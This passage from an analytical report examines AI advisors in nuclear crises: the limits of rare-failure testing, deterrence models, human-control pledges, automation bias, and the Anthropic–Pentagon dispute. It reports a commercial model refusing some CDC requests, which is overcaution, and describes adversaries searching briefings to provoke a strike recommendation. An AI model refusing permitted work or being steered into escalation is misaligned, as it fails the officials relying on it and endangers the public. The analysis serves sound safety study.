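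Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made the answers more alike. But even at a temperature of zero, the advice changed when the researchers reworded the briefing without changing its meaning. Repeatable answers are useful for an audit, but they may still depend on incidental wording in the briefing.

The format of a test can affect a model's advice more than variations within the test do. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to the benchmark's escalation prompts, but in every version and language of the board game, it launched in at least 93% of runs. In the board game, the model was told that its leaders expected to win and that nobody could hit back, which probably explains much of the difference.

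### What 300 clean runs establish

Claude's zero launches in Japanese came from 30 runs. Suppose a model escalates in a fraction *u* of runs. The chance of seeing no escalation in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *u*)^*n*

The chance that a model with escalation rate *u* gets through *n* runs without escalating falls to 5% when *u* is roughly 3/*n*. After 30 clean runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. After 300, the upper limit is about 1%, as in the earlier example of an opponent testing a commercial model. This limit has 95% confidence because a model with a 1% rate would get through 300 runs without escalating only 4.9% of the time.

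Even a 1% rate matters if leaders consult the advisor often. The last column below assumes the true rate is as high as the test allows.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one escalation in 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. Running one question 300 times gives a good estimate of how a model answers that question, but no evidence of how it would answer in the next crisis. Claude's benchmark record therefore looks much stronger than it is. Claude never recommended nuclear use in 29,580 escalation responses, which would suggest a rate below about one in 10,000 if every response were an independent test. But the responses come from only 76 scenarios. Suppose Claude always recommended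 nuclear use in one kind of crisis, and that kind made up 4% of all crises. A random sample of 76 scenarios would still have about a 4.5% chance of missing it. The experts also drew their scenarios from academic literature and past disputes, which may not resemble the next war.

An update to the model, or to its instructions, strictly sets the count back to zero.

### Rare failures and deliberate pressure

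Repeating a test is a slow way to find a rare failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on school mathematics, and at the stricter of its confidence levels, even a million runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about five in a million. Running a crisis simulation a million times would take far more computing than those tests, and somebody would have to judge the answers.

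Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures with less sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and concentrate their sampling on unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one. They then use the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the riskiest question would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

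A factor of ten is impressive for a forecast of that kind, but Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. A company can approximate this by sampling its users' requests, but no government has a large collection of real nuclear crises to sample from.

Crises also unfold in steps, and small errors can add up. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, that record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts, provided every later failure would send it back to the start. The claim covers only 10 attempts if the agent would keep its progress after a failure.

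Suppose that 5% of an AI advisor's recommendations are unwarranted steps up the escalation ladder, and that four such steps lead to war. Over 20 consultations, the chance of war is about 0.01% if leaders return to the bottom of the ladder after each sound recommendation, but 1.6% if every step stays in place. Troops and ships usually stay where leaders have sent them, so the risk in a real crisis is probably closer to the higher figure.

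Random testing is even less informative when an advisor faces an opponent, because the opponent doesn't choose inputs at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that deliberate attacks on a model can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. Suppose one briefing in 10,000 would lead an advisor to recommend surrendering something vital. A test of 300 random briefings has only a 3% chance of including one. An opponent that tried 30,000 on a copy of the model would have a 95% chance of finding one, and could then try to create the situation it describes. A third country that wanted two of its rivals to fight could search for a briefing that leads an advisor to recommend a strike.

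Owners therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on a random sample. They can hire people to attack the advisor and study its internal workings. They can also use ordinary software to block certain recommendations whatever the model produces. A later section covers demands for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

According to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, the US Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a billion under normal conditions and one in a million in an accident, such as an aircraft dropping the weapon. Nobody has run a billion trials to check this, so engineers rely on safety features whose physical behaviour they understand well. Nobody yet understands a language model that well.

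### Deterrence tolerates more error than safety does

A threat can deter even if the advisor behind it is quite erratic, because the opponent in the two-move game only has to believe that the chance of retaliation is above 40%. It also takes few runs to show that an advisor is firm enough. If the true rate were 40%, four runs would all recommend retaliation only 2.6% of the time, so four out of four would show with 95% confidence that the rate is higher. With the 4% threshold from the nuclear crisis, one run that recommends retaliation would meet the same standard. Both inferences still depend on leaders following the advice and on the simulated attack resembling a real one.

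Safety requires the chance of an unwarranted strike to be far smaller, because there are many more occasions for one. Suppose that, over some years, an advisor's firmness prevents one attack, which saves the defender 6. In the same period it assesses 1,000 warnings that turn out to be false, and leaders always follow its advice. If a war costs the defender 96, the advisor does more good than harm only if

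1,000 × *u* × 96 < 6

which requires *u* to be below about one in 16,000. Showing this would take roughly 48,000 clean runs on realistic false alarms, compared with the four needed to show that the advisor is firm enough to deter in the two-move game.

Governments can use this asymmetry by adding a separate check that an attack has happened before anyone acts on a recommendation to retaliate. Suppose the check lets through one false alarm in 1,000 but also misses a fifth of real attacks. If the advisor always recommends retaliation after a real attack, retaliation would still follow 80% of the time, twice what deterrence needs in the two-move game. The advisor could now be allowed to recommend retaliation in up to one in 16 false alarms, and about 50 test runs without such an error could establish that it stays within that limit. This works only if the check and the advisor fail independently.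 If both rely on the same faulty radar, or an opponent can deceive both, the check adds much less protection.

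## AI in real crisis decision support: uses, rules and disputes

Governments rely more on human control than on any other check, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed it for nuclear weapons in some form. But AI can shape a crisis long before a leader makes a decision. A dispute between the US government and the company Anthropic also suggests that a supplier's rules can matter as much as its software.

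### Where AI enters a crisis

The best-documented uses of AI are processing data and planning conventional operations. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro argued for more AI in American nuclear command, control and communications, a system of over 200 military programmes, from radios to satellites. She said AI tools already process images and signals for missile warning. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has focused its AI use on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran.

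| Stage of a crisis | Documented use | Proposed or feared use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Processing sensor data | Faster identification of launches and flight paths |
| Intelligence summaries | Analysis for conventional operations | One combined picture of a nuclear crisis |
| Option generation | Planning conventional operations | Menus of nuclear responses |
| Wargaming | Research simulations | Planning and exercising nuclear forces |
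| Communication between rivals | Little public evidence | Drafting and translating messages |

Conventional uses of AI can still influence nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points out that AI used for intelligence, targeting and decision support could affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an opponent's intentions.

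The case for AI seems strongest in warning of an attack. Mineiro estimated that leaders would have 25 to 30 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile, and argued that faster data processing would give them more of that time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes the same benefit, but warns that AI could also help a country track its rivals' nuclear forces, and those rivals might then doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. In the two-move game, this fear makes deterrence harder by raising *s*, the chance of being punished despite holding back.

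Using AI to generate options needs more caution. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may get a menu of responses that leaves out creative solutions. Such a menu can influence leaders even if the AI recommends nothing. Leaders are less likely to retaliate if it omits every firm reply, and more likely to escalate if it omits every concession. A response ceiling that covers only recommendations would address neither problem. Even Mineiro found the case for using AI to help write nuclear responses less compelling than the case for using it to process data.

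### The rules in late 2026

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the seven states' statements. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states missing from the list.

| State | A recent or especially clear statement | Does it cover information given to leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions (2026) | Yes |
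| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times, whatever the use of AI (2022) | Yes, in a joint paper with the United States and France |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022) | Yes, in the same joint paper |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapons stay under human control (2025) | Unclear |
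| India | Nuclear decisions remain under human control (2026) | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Yes, in an international document it endorsed in 2024 |

The last column matters most for an AI advisor, because its job is to inform decisions. But a promise to involve humans in informing leaders doesn't exclude AI. Having an analyst check a machine's summary for ten seconds might satisfy that promise.

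In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or say how either country would verify it. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds little clarity about what such terms mean or where governments stand on them.

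In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the three safeguards named in the section: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records that the section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable duty. The section also covers only how people carry out the president's decision, not how the president reaches it.

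These promises may be easy to keep. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand the launch decision to a machine anyway. The promises rule out an automatic launcher and a nuclear delegate but leave the role of advisor almost unregulated. They also don't show an opponent how often leaders follow the advice, which determined whether a gentle advisor weakened deterrence.

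### What a human decision-maker does not guarantee

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right. The people without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

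A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to over-rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security theme. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader who has had a few briefings on AI could easily belong to the middle group. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a president facing a nuclear decision might be far more careful or far more desperate for guidance.

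Soldiers have made similar mistakes in war. In the CSIS debate, Paul Scharre, who opposed relying more on AI in nuclear command, described how the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were in the loop, but they didn't understand the highly automated system they were operating.

Automation bias can undo most of the benefit of a separate check. In the previous section's example, the check stopped all but one in 1,000 false alarms, so the tolerable error rate for the advisor was one mistaken recommendation to retaliate in every 16 false alarms. If the check is instead a person who accepts the advisor's recommendation without review 10% of the time, about 10% of the advisor's mistaken recommendations get through, and the tolerable error rate falls to about one in 1,600.

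Automation bias can also weaken deterrence. In an earlier example, leaders who would retaliate 70% of the time on their own could no longer deter an attack once they followed a dovish advisor more than about 43% of the time. The bias could push them past that limit without anyone deciding to rely on the machine more. Keeping a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee either restraint or a credible threat.

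People sometimes correct machines. Scharre explained that Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for a surprise attack. Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new. Scharre argued that an AI would lack this context, but that argument is much weaker now because a current language model could easily flag five missiles as an odd first strike. Testing a model on Petrov's case would prove little, though, since his story is almost certainly in its training data. Someone in Petrov's position today would also need the time and confidence to disagree with a system that had been right every other time.

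### A hypothetical missile attack

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contracts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

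*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, posed a hypothetical to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael asked whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them.

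People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, but in that version the weapon was an intercontinental missile and the meeting was in January. The official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. In a later court declaration, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception.

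Anthropic called the claim that Amodei had asked for such a call "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence, and sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception.

Both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic could have offered a general procedure for exceptions in the meeting and a written one for missile defence in its drafts. The court found no evidence in the administrative record that Anthropic had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policy, which counts against Michael's broader accusation that it wanted an "approval role" in military decisions.

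### The designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning its products could endanger national security systems. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

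The government relied on two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | A procurement security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so that it stops working as needed |
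| View of the motive | The government was punishing a critic | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court emphasised that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see the questions officials ask. The limits in Anthropic's usage policy were "purely contractual". The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it.

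The appeals court focused more on the next model than on the current one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and its motives, even if noble, made no difference under the 2018 law. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns deception and should not reach a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

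On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the case was still going in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

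### When a supplier's limits affect deterrence

Anthropic's restrictions concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, so this is not a case of an AI advisor refusing to recommend retaliation. But it does show how a supplier's limits can become part of what an opponent thinks a state is able to do. They can reach the battlefield in three ways:

- A contract can forbid a use, or require permission for it.
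- Training can make a model refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.
- A supplier can decline to provide the next version, or can train it to behave differently.

Even a small doubt about a supplier can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defence that depends on AI stops half of all attacks, which lowers the retaliation threshold to 14%, as in the earlier example of denial. If the challenger sees a 20% chance that the supplier's limits will keep the AI out of action, it expects only 40% of attacks to fail, and the threshold rises to about 21%. Because this depends on what the challenger believes, a false report that a phone call is required could do as much damage as a real requirement.

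Pentagon officials therefore had a reasonable concern, but they could have made the problem worse by telling reporters that the military might have to phone a company during a missile attack. This publicised a weakness that may not have existed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. A written exception for missile defence would have removed most of that uncertainty in this case while giving up little restraint, because shooting down a missile is defence by denial.

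Accepting "all lawful uses" wouldn't remove every limit either. It changes what the government is allowed to ask, but a model trained to avoid force will still tend to advise against it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, said at the hearing that AI would be "totally different" in three months. An opponent that expects the next version to be less likely to recommend force has a reason to wait for it. A government can guard against this by testing new versions and keeping the old one until a replacement passes.

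The ruling could also make suppliers less open. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That supplier may not disclose its model's weaknesses, or may put its restrictions only in the model's training, where they are harder to see than in a contract. Leaders who could have planned around a limit in a contract might then discover it only during an attack.

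### What the proposals would protect

Four kinds of proposal would go beyond the pledges, and they protect different things.

| Proposal | Does it protect restraint? | Does it protect credibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable safety case | Yes, if the evidence covers false alarms | Only if it also covers advice after a real attack |
| Fail-safe reviews | Yes | Indirectly, by making an unprovoked strike seem less likely |
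| Operational tests of human control | Yes | Yes, if they show that leaders can respond without the AI |
| Wider use in nuclear command | Disputed | Yes, if the systems work under attack |

In 2026, Matlin and Riedl proposed an auditable safety case, a documented argument for a system's safety that someone other than its author can check. For an advisor that supports deterrence, the case would need to show that the advisor holds back when there has been no attack and that it doesn't always recommend conceding after one. If the case covered only restraint, an opponent could infer that it could attack without facing retaliation.

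Owners could handle this by publishing only the evidence that the advisor never recommends an unprovoked strike. Auditors with security clearance could examine the advice it gives after an attack and certify only that it doesn't always recommend conceding. That would reassure opponents without revealing the advisor's limit. The evidence would still be incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

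Fail-safe reviews, which are broader, are periodic, independent examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them to cover AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for a language model.

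Such reviews mainly protect restraint, but they can help deterrence too. With the payoffs from the nuclear crisis, the challenger holds back only if the chance of retaliation exceeds 0.04 + 0.96*s*, where *s* is the chance of an accidental strike. If a review lowers the challenger's estimate of *s* from 5% to 2%, the threshold falls from 8.8% to 5.9%. This requires the challenger to know about the review and believe it, so a government gains less from a secret one.

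The third approach is to make the promise of human control something that inspectors or rivals could test. The Arms Control Association's article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. One possible test is an exercise in which the AI gives bad advice and observers record whether anyone overrules it. Repeating it would directly measure the deference rate, which was 10% in the earlier example. However, showing that staff defer less than 1% of the time would take about 300 exercises without a single lapse.

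Exercises could also show opponents that leaders can respond without the AI. An opponent would then gain less from disabling the system or from knowing that its advice is restrained.

The Arms Control Association's September editorial suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would work like a response ceiling that the model can't bypass. If they block only actions by machines, human leaders can still threaten to escalate beyond that ceiling, preserving the deterrent. The association also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. Such reports would need the same care as a safety case, because a full account of an advisor's limits would help an opponent exploit them.

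Mineiro argued for using AI almost everywhere in nuclear command except to release weapons automatically, a position she admitted was a little exaggerated for the debate. She started from the requirement that nuclear weapons always be available to the president and never go off by accident or without authority. The first condition corresponds closely to credibility and the second to restraint. Better sensors and communications help with the first, and more time to think may help with the second.

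Scharre doubted the second benefit, because a prediction that leaders don't trust might only add confusion, and one they trust too much could be worse. He argued that AI fails in situations unlike its training data, and that nobody has data from a nuclear war. He also pointed out that self-driving cars improved through real accidents, which would be too dangerous in nuclear command. AI has improved a great deal since the debate in January 2025, but testing it in a real nuclear crisis is still a problem.

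Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Scharre argued that the military makes mistakes with technology, citing a 2007 incident in which the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours. During that time, a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing they were missing. Chris Andrews, the debate's discussant, replied that an automatic alert might have helped, and Scharre agreed that simple checks of this kind could be useful. Mineiro insisted that AI should not replace human judgement. She also conceded that if AI-supplied information contributed to a disaster, investigators would not always be able to trace who was responsible.

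Mineiro's case is probably strongest for communications that can survive an attack. Like Perimeter, they would give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and an opponent that knew about them would have less hope of disarming those leaders by surprise. AI that finds faults or keeps messages getting through could therefore support both restraint and credibility without recommending whether to retaliate.
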